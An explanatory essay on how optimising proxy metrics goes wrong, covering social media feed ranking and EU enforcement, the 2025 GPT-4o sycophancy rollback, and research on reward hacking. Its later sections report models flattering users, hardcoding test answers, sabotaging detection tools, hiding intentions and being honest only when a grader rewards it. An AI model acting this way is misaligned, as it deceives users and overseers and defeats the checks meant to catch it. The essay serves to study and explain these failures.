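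Facebook use did not fall when the company stopped counting angry reactions in its ranking, but hiding toxic posts altogether did reduce use. Companies can find improvements that don't reduce use by testing, but they need a reason beyond engagement to make those that do, and that reason may have to come from outside the company.

### Proposals for better metrics

Companies already use surveys. *On YouTube's recommendation system* (Goodrow, 2021), by a YouTube engineering executive, explains that the company asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few people answer, and a user who scrolls past 200 posts a day and answers one question a week would rate only one post in 1,400. YouTube therefore trains a model on the answers and uses its predictions for everyone else.

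That is a sensible way to use sparse data, but it puts two proxies between the ranking and the goal. The model predicts a survey answer, and the answer stands in for whether the video was worth watching. People who answer surveys may differ from those who don't, and some will give the answer that sounds respectable. Optimising heavily for predicted ratings would also favour whatever makes people give a good rating in the moment, a problem OpenAI later had when it trained a chatbot on users' approval. Surveys still seem worth having because their errors differ from those of clicks. For example, people may click on a video because of a misleading headline and then give it one star.

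Another option is to use quality signals, which are estimates of some property of the post or its source, such as whether a news site is reliable. One version considers who approves of a post as well as how many people do. If people who usually disagree both like a post, its popularity is less likely to come from one side's hostility to the other. X uses this principle in Community Notes, where a note correcting a post appears only if raters whose past ratings differ find it helpful.

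*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), based on a workshop with people from industry and academia, found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps more users coming back. It also found that adding quality signals and survey answers can increase retention further. If so, companies' and users' interests overlap more than a simple choice between money and quality would suggest. However, the evidence came largely from companies' own tests, and companies are more likely to publicise changes that helped their business.

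Using several metrics at once makes it harder to do well by exploiting a flaw in any one of them. But software that ranks posts must combine the metrics into a single order, so someone still has to decide how much of one to give up for another. Facebook faced this choice in 2020, according to *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* by Roose, Isaac and Frenkel in the New York Times. The company had asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that posts with high reach were more likely to be rated bad. It trained a model to predict the answers and pushed down posts that the model rated as bad. This reduced the amount of objectionable content users saw, but they also opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker version that did not reduce visits, and the company approved it, putting visits ahead of a larger reduction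 in objectionable content.

Ordinary experiments may also be too short. A slightly annoying change can raise clicks for two weeks but drive users away over a year. Meta's data scientists described the reverse case in *Notifications: why less is more* (2022). When Facebook sent some users far fewer notifications, they visited less at first, but after about a year they were visiting more than before. A team that judged the change after a few weeks would have abandoned it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, recommends in *Better Feeds* (2025) that platforms withhold recent changes from comparison groups of users for a year or longer and publish what they learn.

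Such groups carry a risk of their own when the change withheld is a protection from a known danger, rather than a new feature designed to increase use, because their members stay exposed to that danger. According to a sealed document obtained by Bloomberg, TikTok withheld a safety change from 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, to measure the effect on engagement (Stanciuc, 2026, *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*). The change was meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that the group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Nobody can know whether the change would have altered what happened. Medical trials have rules for ending a comparison once the evidence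 of benefit is strong enough, but feeds mostly have no equivalent.

*Reliance on metrics is a fundamental challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2022) argues that current AI is unusually good at optimising metrics and therefore unusually likely to bring out their flaws, and that no refinement will produce a metric free of this problem. It recommends using several metrics instead of one, having outsiders audit the algorithm, combining numbers with qualitative accounts, and involving the people the system affects most. The Polish party's complaint was a qualitative account of this kind, and from it Facebook could learn how people were responding to the metric, which it could not learn from the points.

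Their advice works best if the company keeps some of its metrics out of the ranking. A survey is more trustworthy if engineers use it only as a check and never train on it. Once it feeds into the score, a rise in its results may mean only that the software has found posts that get good answers. Engineers will be strongly tempted to train on it anyway, because it is the best measure they have.

### The Digital Services Act

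The European Union has gone furthest in making platforms legally responsible for the effects of ranking. Its Digital Services Act places special duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to identify and assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, including harm to public health, minors and users' physical and mental well-being. The assessment must consider how the design of the recommender system, the software that ranks the feed, contributes to these risks. Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them, and Article 37 requires an independent audit every year.

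The Act does not prescribe a metric or forbid ranking by engagement. It also does not contain the phrase "addictive design", as Negreiro and Anaç (2026) point out in *Addictive design on online platforms*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, relies on the Act's general duty to assess and reduce risks to well-being. In 2026 it applied that duty to feeds in three sets of preliminary findings.

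| Date | Platforms | Subject | Examples of changes the Commission wants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design | Disable infinite scroll over time; introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night; adapt the recommender system |
| 10 July | Facebook and Instagram | Addictive design | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default; introduce effective breaks; make the recommender system less engagement-oriented |
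| 6 November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" of similar videos | Rely more on explicit preferences; stop using viewing time as a signal; make user controls easier to find and use; test the algorithm regularly |

The February case was mostly about features around the feed. The European Commission objected that TikTok constantly rewards users with new videos and puts them into "autopilot mode" (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It also preliminarily found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok could presumably have measured both easily. In July, the Commission made similar preliminary findings against Meta, saying that users can easily dismiss the time-management tools on Instagram and Facebook, and that parental controls work only for parents with enough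 time and technical skill (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026).

The November findings concern the ranking itself. Officials told Martin that EU regulators had never before directly challenged the engagement-based recommender system of a major platform. With advice from mental health specialists and system designers, they examined about 20,000 videos, deliberately choosing ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Videos about what someone eats in a day may be harmless individually but harmful when hundreds appear in a row. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how the feed recommends more of one type of content the more a user interacts with it.

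When a teenager who is unhappy about their weight watches a dieting video to the end, the model raises its estimate of how long they will watch similar videos. Those videos then score higher and appear more often, and each one the teenager watches confirms the estimate. The ranking formula has no term for how the teenager feels afterwards. TikTok offers a "not interested" button, but the European Commission preliminarily found that it may not change the feed enough because the algorithm gives viewing time priority over the user's stated choice. In the formula, this means that the weight on the explicit signal is too small. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the press release containing the Commission's finding.

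Viewing time is the signal that takes users the least thought to give, and dropping it would probably help someone who watches sad videos without wanting more of them. It would do less for a user who says they want videos about losing weight, because a feed that follows stated preferences would keep showing them. Milli and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when ranking by stated preferences filtered out political opponents. Protecting users who ask for weight-loss videos requires something besides their preferences, such as a limit on how many similar videos appear in a row.

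Isola (2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk assessment in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* In the assessment, TikTok accepts that repeated viewing of "Concentrated Content" can harm well-being even when each video follows the rules. TikTok says it already uses "dispersion" models to break up runs of similar videos, and on this basis it lowered its rating of the risk from medium-high to medium. But it does not state in the assessment how much repetition the models allow. Its evidence for the lower rating includes the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion applies to videos that do not break those rules, so removals are not evidence of whether it works. Isola also notes that TikTok measured its user tools by how many people had adopted them and not by their effect.

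TikTok was using a poor proxy to assess its own safety measures. A law that requires risk assessments can have the same problem as a feed that maximises clicks, if a company produces numbers that meet the formal requirement without measuring the harm. Commission officials told Martin that they keep their specific testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them. They also said that they had not needed access to the exact algorithm, which suggests that outside auditors can learn a lot from what a feed delivers.

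### Replies, fines and the state of the cases

TikTok rejects the findings. In February it called them a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform and promised to challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In November it responded that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that users have direct and intuitive control over what they see (Dittmer, 2026, *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*). TikTok and Meta both have the right to inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing before any decision.

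Some legal scholars also have doubts. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the legal basis of the Meta findings is contestable and that the case is better understood as strategy and symbolism. The companies can reasonably ask how they were supposed to know that a general duty to reduce risks ruled out infinite scroll. Dittmer, whose article draws on Amnesty International's research into TikTok, argues that the lack of clear standards also slows enforcement, because regulators have to prove that a platform's measures are inadequate without standards to judge them against. Dittmer wants binding design rules that companies must show they meet.

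If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, which had revenue of roughly $201 billion in 2025, the maximum is about $12 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*. TikTok's maximum depends on whether the 6% applies to its own turnover or to that of its parent company, ByteDance. Negreiro and Anaç put TikTok's own turnover at over €30 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum about €1.8 billion. Stokel-Walker applies the 6% to ByteDance, which reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion that year, so the maximum would be about $11 billion.

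As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a final decision in any of the three cases, and neither company had been fined over its feed. TikTok could be fined in 2027 unless it resolves the issue, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and that of Meta in May 2024, so the feeds had kept running through more than two and a half years of investigation.

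Other proceedings under the Act have moved further, but on different matters. The first fine went to X in December 2025, over its blue ticks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The Commission has accepted commitments from Meta on tools for reporting illegal content and challenging moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). On 3 December 2026 it issued further preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements.

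New legislation may settle how platforms can rank content before these cases do. In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would bar platforms from basing recommendations to children on engagement alone. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. The provision might change little in practice, since a platform could technically comply by adding a survey term with a very small weight to its formula.

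## The ChatGPT update that rewarded flattery

Users' ratings can mislead a company much as their clicks do. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, a chatbot that 500 million people used each week. The updated model praised bad ideas and agreed with users too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained what had happened in a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

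### How user ratings entered the training

OpenAI starts with a model that has learned from a large body of text, trains it on examples of good answers, and then applies reinforcement learning. In that last stage, several reward signals score each answer on whether it is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI chooses how much weight to give each signal, much as a social media company chooses how much weight to give each prediction it uses to rank a feed.

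The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had good reason to want this information, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because it records how an answer seemed at the time. For example, a user may click thumbs-up when ChatGPT calls their business plan brilliant, even if the plan fails months later.

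The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Separate tests can miss a combined effect like this. As a hypothetical example, suppose that the existing signals score a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and that each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.08 towards flattery. Any one change leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.12, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.04, so training starts to favour it.

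OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment that removed the changes one at a time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) put more of the blame on the ratings in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that staff concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

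### What the tests found before release

OpenAI checked the update in four ways.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users | Good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide | Among the best of the candidate versions |
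| Expert testing | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |

In the A/B tests, OpenAI gave different versions to different users, as social media companies do when they test new ranking weights. A version that staff called HH won. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone disagreed, and one member said that HH was too prone to prolonging conversations and validating users in over-the-top language.

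The two sources differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the New York Times that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In either case, OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its Model Spec discouraged the behaviour and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022.

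OpenAI therefore had to choose between good results on its metrics and the impressions of a few experts. It released the update, which was understandable because the metrics were the larger body of evidence. However, the A/B tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the training had just rewarded the model for earning good ones. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both the tests and the training. The expert testers were the only check that did not depend on users' approval or on a fixed set of prompts.

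### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". Complaints began right away. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery quickly by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid new faults. ChatGPT stayed online throughout. Most users therefore had the unmodified update for two or three days, and then a toned-down version until the rollback reached them.

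The version OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March and was also too flattering. Altman had acknowledged this when he complained about "the last couple of" updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI could only roll back to versions it had already built, and each of those combined good and bad changes.

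The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The update was in use for a few days, so it cannot account for problems that continued through the spring and summer. These cases also cannot show how often the chatbot caused a crisis, made one worse or was merely in use at the time.

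### What became of the promised changes

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as grounds to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, test for sycophancy before release, invite volunteers to try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In its first account, it had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose between several personalities.

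The best-documented change is in testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on the model that replaced GPT-4o that August, gives sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 chat model, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

OpenAI achieved this partly by using a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. The score directly discouraged flattery, but using it this way also turned a measure of sycophancy into a target. A model might learn to avoid the phrases that the grader penalises while still agreeing too readily. The results from real conversations are somewhat reassuring, though if the grader missed some kinds of sycophancy in training, it would miss them there too.

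OpenAI later tested for related problems. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts, which the company says reduced undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. OpenAI also added test prompts for emotional reliance on the chatbot. In 2026, it ran an emotional-reliance test on another ChatGPT model, GPT-5.5 Instant, before releasing it. The scores fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant, and trials with users showed no increase in bad responses. The company said it would keep monitoring the model and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. These documents do not specify how bad a result would have to be to stop a launch.

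OpenAI gave users a choice of personalities in 2025. It has also become more open about small updates. By late October 2026, its *Deployment safety* page listed separate safety documents for incremental changes to its GPT-6 models.

OpenAI still wanted people to use ChatGPT more. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and circulated a memo setting a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. The spokesperson may be right, but in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more.

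### Do people prefer flattering answers?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. In every post they used, the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A company that trained or selected models by such ratings would favour the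 chatbot that left people less willing to repair their relationships.

The study had no neutral chatbot, so disapproval may have caused part of the difference. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included one. In that study, 500 people talked to unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, users of the flattering chatbot were no more certain of their views than users of the neutral one. They spent as much time with other people but were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

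Flattering advice can still be useful. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give away, and asked which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, which offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had used the chatbot than if they had not. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had expected the choices to move further apart. People probably learned something from the chatbot and discounted its flattery. Most of the decisions concerned money and policy, though, and people may find it harder to discount flattery when they ask about a quarrel with a friend.

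When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot even more flattering, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. Similarly, participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) gave a strictly objective chatbot 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a very flattering one 4.47, but rated an ordinary chatbot about as well as the flattering ones. People seem to like how agreeable chatbots already are, and extra flattery adds little. This fits the public reaction to HH better than it fits OpenAI's A/B tests, in which users preferred HH. However, HH differed from the other versions in more than its flattery, and the people who complained may not have been typical users.

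### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Many users objected strongly, though few had missed HH, which was only days old when OpenAI withdrew it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days. One student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours and offered GPT-4o to paying customers again, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

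In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from that week under the hashtag #keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13% described depending on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why some people objected but not how common the objections were.

OpenAI then limited GPT-4o without removing it. In September 2025 Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. The company also made GPT-5's successors warmer in response to the complaints. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so 0.1% could still be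 hundreds of thousands of people.

Users had two weeks' notice. After the first removal, Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* had argued that they deserve at least several months, except where a model poses a risk of catastrophic harm. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o before the deadline. On 17 February, OpenAI removed the version that matched ChatGPT's later GPT-4o from its programming interface, though developers could still use an older version there.

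*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern in itself. GPT-4o did nothing to stay in service, but its users campaigned to keep it, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to listen to paying customers. As a result, OpenAI kept offering GPT-4o for another six months, although the model had scored nearly three times as high for sycophancy as its replacement.

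## Language models that learn to exploit their training scores

ChatGPT became more flattering partly because OpenAI scored its answers by how much users liked them. Flattery doesn't affect the automatic checks that developers use to score programming tasks, but language models can learn to pass those checks without doing the tasks.

### Training against automated checks

In a typical set-up, the developer gives the model a programming task in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from real systems. The model writes a program, and the developer's software tests it. The score may be 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The model attempts the task many times, and training makes whatever it did in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

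Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the nth prime number, and the tests check that the 5th prime is 11 and the 10th is 29. A correct program calculates the primes, but a much shorter one can return 11 when the input is 5 and 29 when it is 10, without calculating anything. The shorter program is useless for any other input, but both programs score 1, so training reinforces both.

Training favours the shortcut most on hard tasks. Suppose 1% of the model's attempts use the shortcut and these always pass. If ordinary attempts pass 90% of the time, shortcuts make up about 1.1% of passing attempts, so training barely favours them. If ordinary attempts pass only 10% of the time, shortcuts make up about 9% of passing attempts, so training favours them much more strongly.

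### Over-optimisation of a learned reward

Researchers had already measured a related problem in reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how far a developer can optimise against a reward model before the answers get worse. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as correct. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. Then they optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the scores from both the smaller models and the large one.

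The small model's score, the proxy, kept rising. The large model's score rose at first, peaked and then fell. When the researchers generated n answers and kept the one with the best proxy score, the true score R followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would normally produce. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The constant α reflects how much optimisation helps at the start, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. The true score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. For reinforcement learning the formula was d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

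The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to show the shape of the curve.

| Answers compared (n) | Distance d | True score R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Searching harder eventually finds something worse here, whereas in the bell-curve example of Goodhart's law it always found something better. Gao and colleagues note that simple bell-curve noise cannot produce such a decline, so either the errors were of a different sort or another variant of Goodhart's law applied.

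Larger reward models and more training data improved the true score. The usual penalty for drifting too far from the original model did not, and had the same effect as stopping the training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. The true score also came from another model, whose errors may differ from people's. The curve has held up reasonably well since. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits training methods that have no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for the true score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study did not identify an explicit law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data.

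### Anthropic's study of reward hacking

Gao and colleagues measured how good the answers were. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tests also starts to behave worse elsewhere.

The researchers started with a model trained only on text and taught it about shortcuts, either by training it further on documents that described them or by giving it instructions in the prompt. One shortcut was to end the test program early with a code that signals success. They then applied reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks where the shortcuts worked. As they expected, the model learned to use the shortcuts.

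The researchers also tested the model on matters unrelated to passing programming tests. They asked about its goals, gave it chances to cooperate with malicious people, and had it work as a programming agent on safety research. Its results on all of these tests got sharply worse at about the point in training when it learned to take the shortcuts. About half of its responses to questions about its goals contained private reasoning about hiding bad intentions behind a friendly answer. When asked to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, although training had never rewarded it for sabotage or for this kind of reasoning.

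Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts made the model behave well in chats, but much of its bad behaviour remained in agent tasks. A developer who tested the model only in chats would have missed this.

Three remedies worked much better. One was to stop the shortcuts from succeeding, so that the model never learned them. Another was to use more varied safety training, including examples from outside ordinary chat. The third, inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that the shortcuts were acceptable, which took a single line in the instructions. This reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, although the model still used shortcuts in more than 99% of its attempts.

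### Why permission reduced the wider harm

Permission to cheat can make a model behave better, probably because of the text that language models learn from. In that text, people who cheat on tests often deceive others in other ways too. When training rewards a forbidden shortcut, the model may become more like a person who breaks rules, which affects its behaviour in other situations. If the instructions allow the shortcut, the model is doing as asked when it takes it, so it can earn the same reward without becoming more like a rule-breaker.

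People draw a similar distinction between picking a lock on a locksmiths' course and picking the lock on a neighbour's door. Both teach the same skill, but only the second is practice in burglary.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, say more generally that the permission narrows the gap between the behaviour developers intend and the behaviour training rewards. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that if the instructions forbid a shortcut that the check rewards, a model that obeys scores lower than one that cheats, so training selects against obedience. Once the shortcut is allowed, an obedient model can score just as well.

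In the Anthropic study, it was enough to describe the task as an unusual one in which the model only had to make the grading script pass. This wording led to fewer shortcuts than openly inviting the model to cheat. Anthropic said it had begun using the method to train Claude.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

A model may take shortcuts out of habit, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran to the right. It may also have learned the more flexible strategy of working out what the grader (the automated process that scores its output) will reward, and doing that. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like a well-meaning one whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

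Their solution was to change what the model believed about the grader and see whether its behaviour followed. They made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite style. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If f is a feature of the code, G the grader and D the other party, the measure is

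R(G prefers f, D does not) − R(D prefers f, G does not),

where R is the share of programs that contain f. A large positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers mostly reported the difference in log-odds, because a feature that already appears in 95% of programs has little room to become more common.

A simpler design, in which the documents described only one party's preferences, failed in early trials. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style. Putting two parties in direct conflict removes that ambiguity. Stating the preferences in the prompt would not have worked well either, since a capable model may recognise the conflict as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and submitted the code that users preferred.

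To check the method, the researchers trained one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please.

They then applied it to checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OpenAI's o3 from a capability-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, the results changed comparatively little.

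A program's style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but could finish its task only by breaking that promise. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that preferred honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

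| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had already broken the promise at a rate close to 87% before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to be dishonest. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty cut broken promises to 9%, even though the documents for that case also described a leadership that wanted the task finished. The checkpoint's honesty seems to have depended largely on what it expected the grader to reward.

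A model that is honest because it expects a grader to reward honesty will do well in a safety test, where it is obviously being graded. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave when nobody is scoring it or when the scoring is flawed. Training against bad behaviour has the same weakness, since it may teach the model only where graders penalise that behaviour.

Reward hacking and reward-seeking also appear to be connected. A version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

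### When training favours reward-seeking

The o3 results come from a single training run, and other runs might turn out differently. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research study the general question in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which Apollo Research published on 3 December 2026. They introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that describes the training pressures that make a trait, such as a habit of reasoning about the grader, more or less common. They tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups.

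A much simpler calculation than theirs gives the basic idea. Suppose a share p of a model's attempts show some trait and earn an average reward of S, while the remaining attempts earn L. The pressure on the trait is then roughly

p(1 − p)(S − L).

This is the covariance between having the trait and earning reward. The trait spreads if attempts that show it earn more reward on average than those that don't (S is greater than L), and fades if they earn less. For the same difference in reward, the pressure is about 25 times stronger when half of the attempts show the trait than when 1% do, so a trait can stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly.

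The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. Suppose a model trains for 1,000 rounds. If every round uses the same kind of task, the model may become so good at it that thinking about the grader adds nothing, and S − L shrinks to zero. If the rounds cover 100 kinds of task, the model gets only ten rounds of practice at each. But every task has a grader, so the model can still use all 1,000 rounds to practise working out what graders reward.

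This reasoning assumes that the habit carries over from one task to another and is rewarded. The same reasoning applies to useful general skills such as arithmetic, which helps with many tasks and isn't a cause for concern. Redwood Research regards reward-seeking as one of several motivations that would score well in training, and considers it far from certain that any of them will develop.

### Comparing the remedies

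Varying the coin's position across training levels helped the CoinRun agent, because running to the right no longer reliably earned the reward. Variety works less well against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly works out what each grader rewards will keep scoring well however much the tasks vary.

Varied safety training did help in Anthropic's study, where the bad behaviour had survived in the kinds of task that the chat prompts didn't cover. The two findings are compatible because varied training exposes a habit that fails in some of the new situations, but a reward-seeking model may not fail in any situation with a competent grader.

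Repairing the checks addresses the cause more directly. In the prime-number example, the developer could run the program on hundreds of random inputs and keep the model from reading the tests, so that the shortcut would earn no reward. But finding every hole is difficult, and a partial repair may remove only the crude shortcuts that a reviewer would have spotted anyway. Hidden tests can also leak. Højmark and colleagues cite a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organisation, in which the model put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

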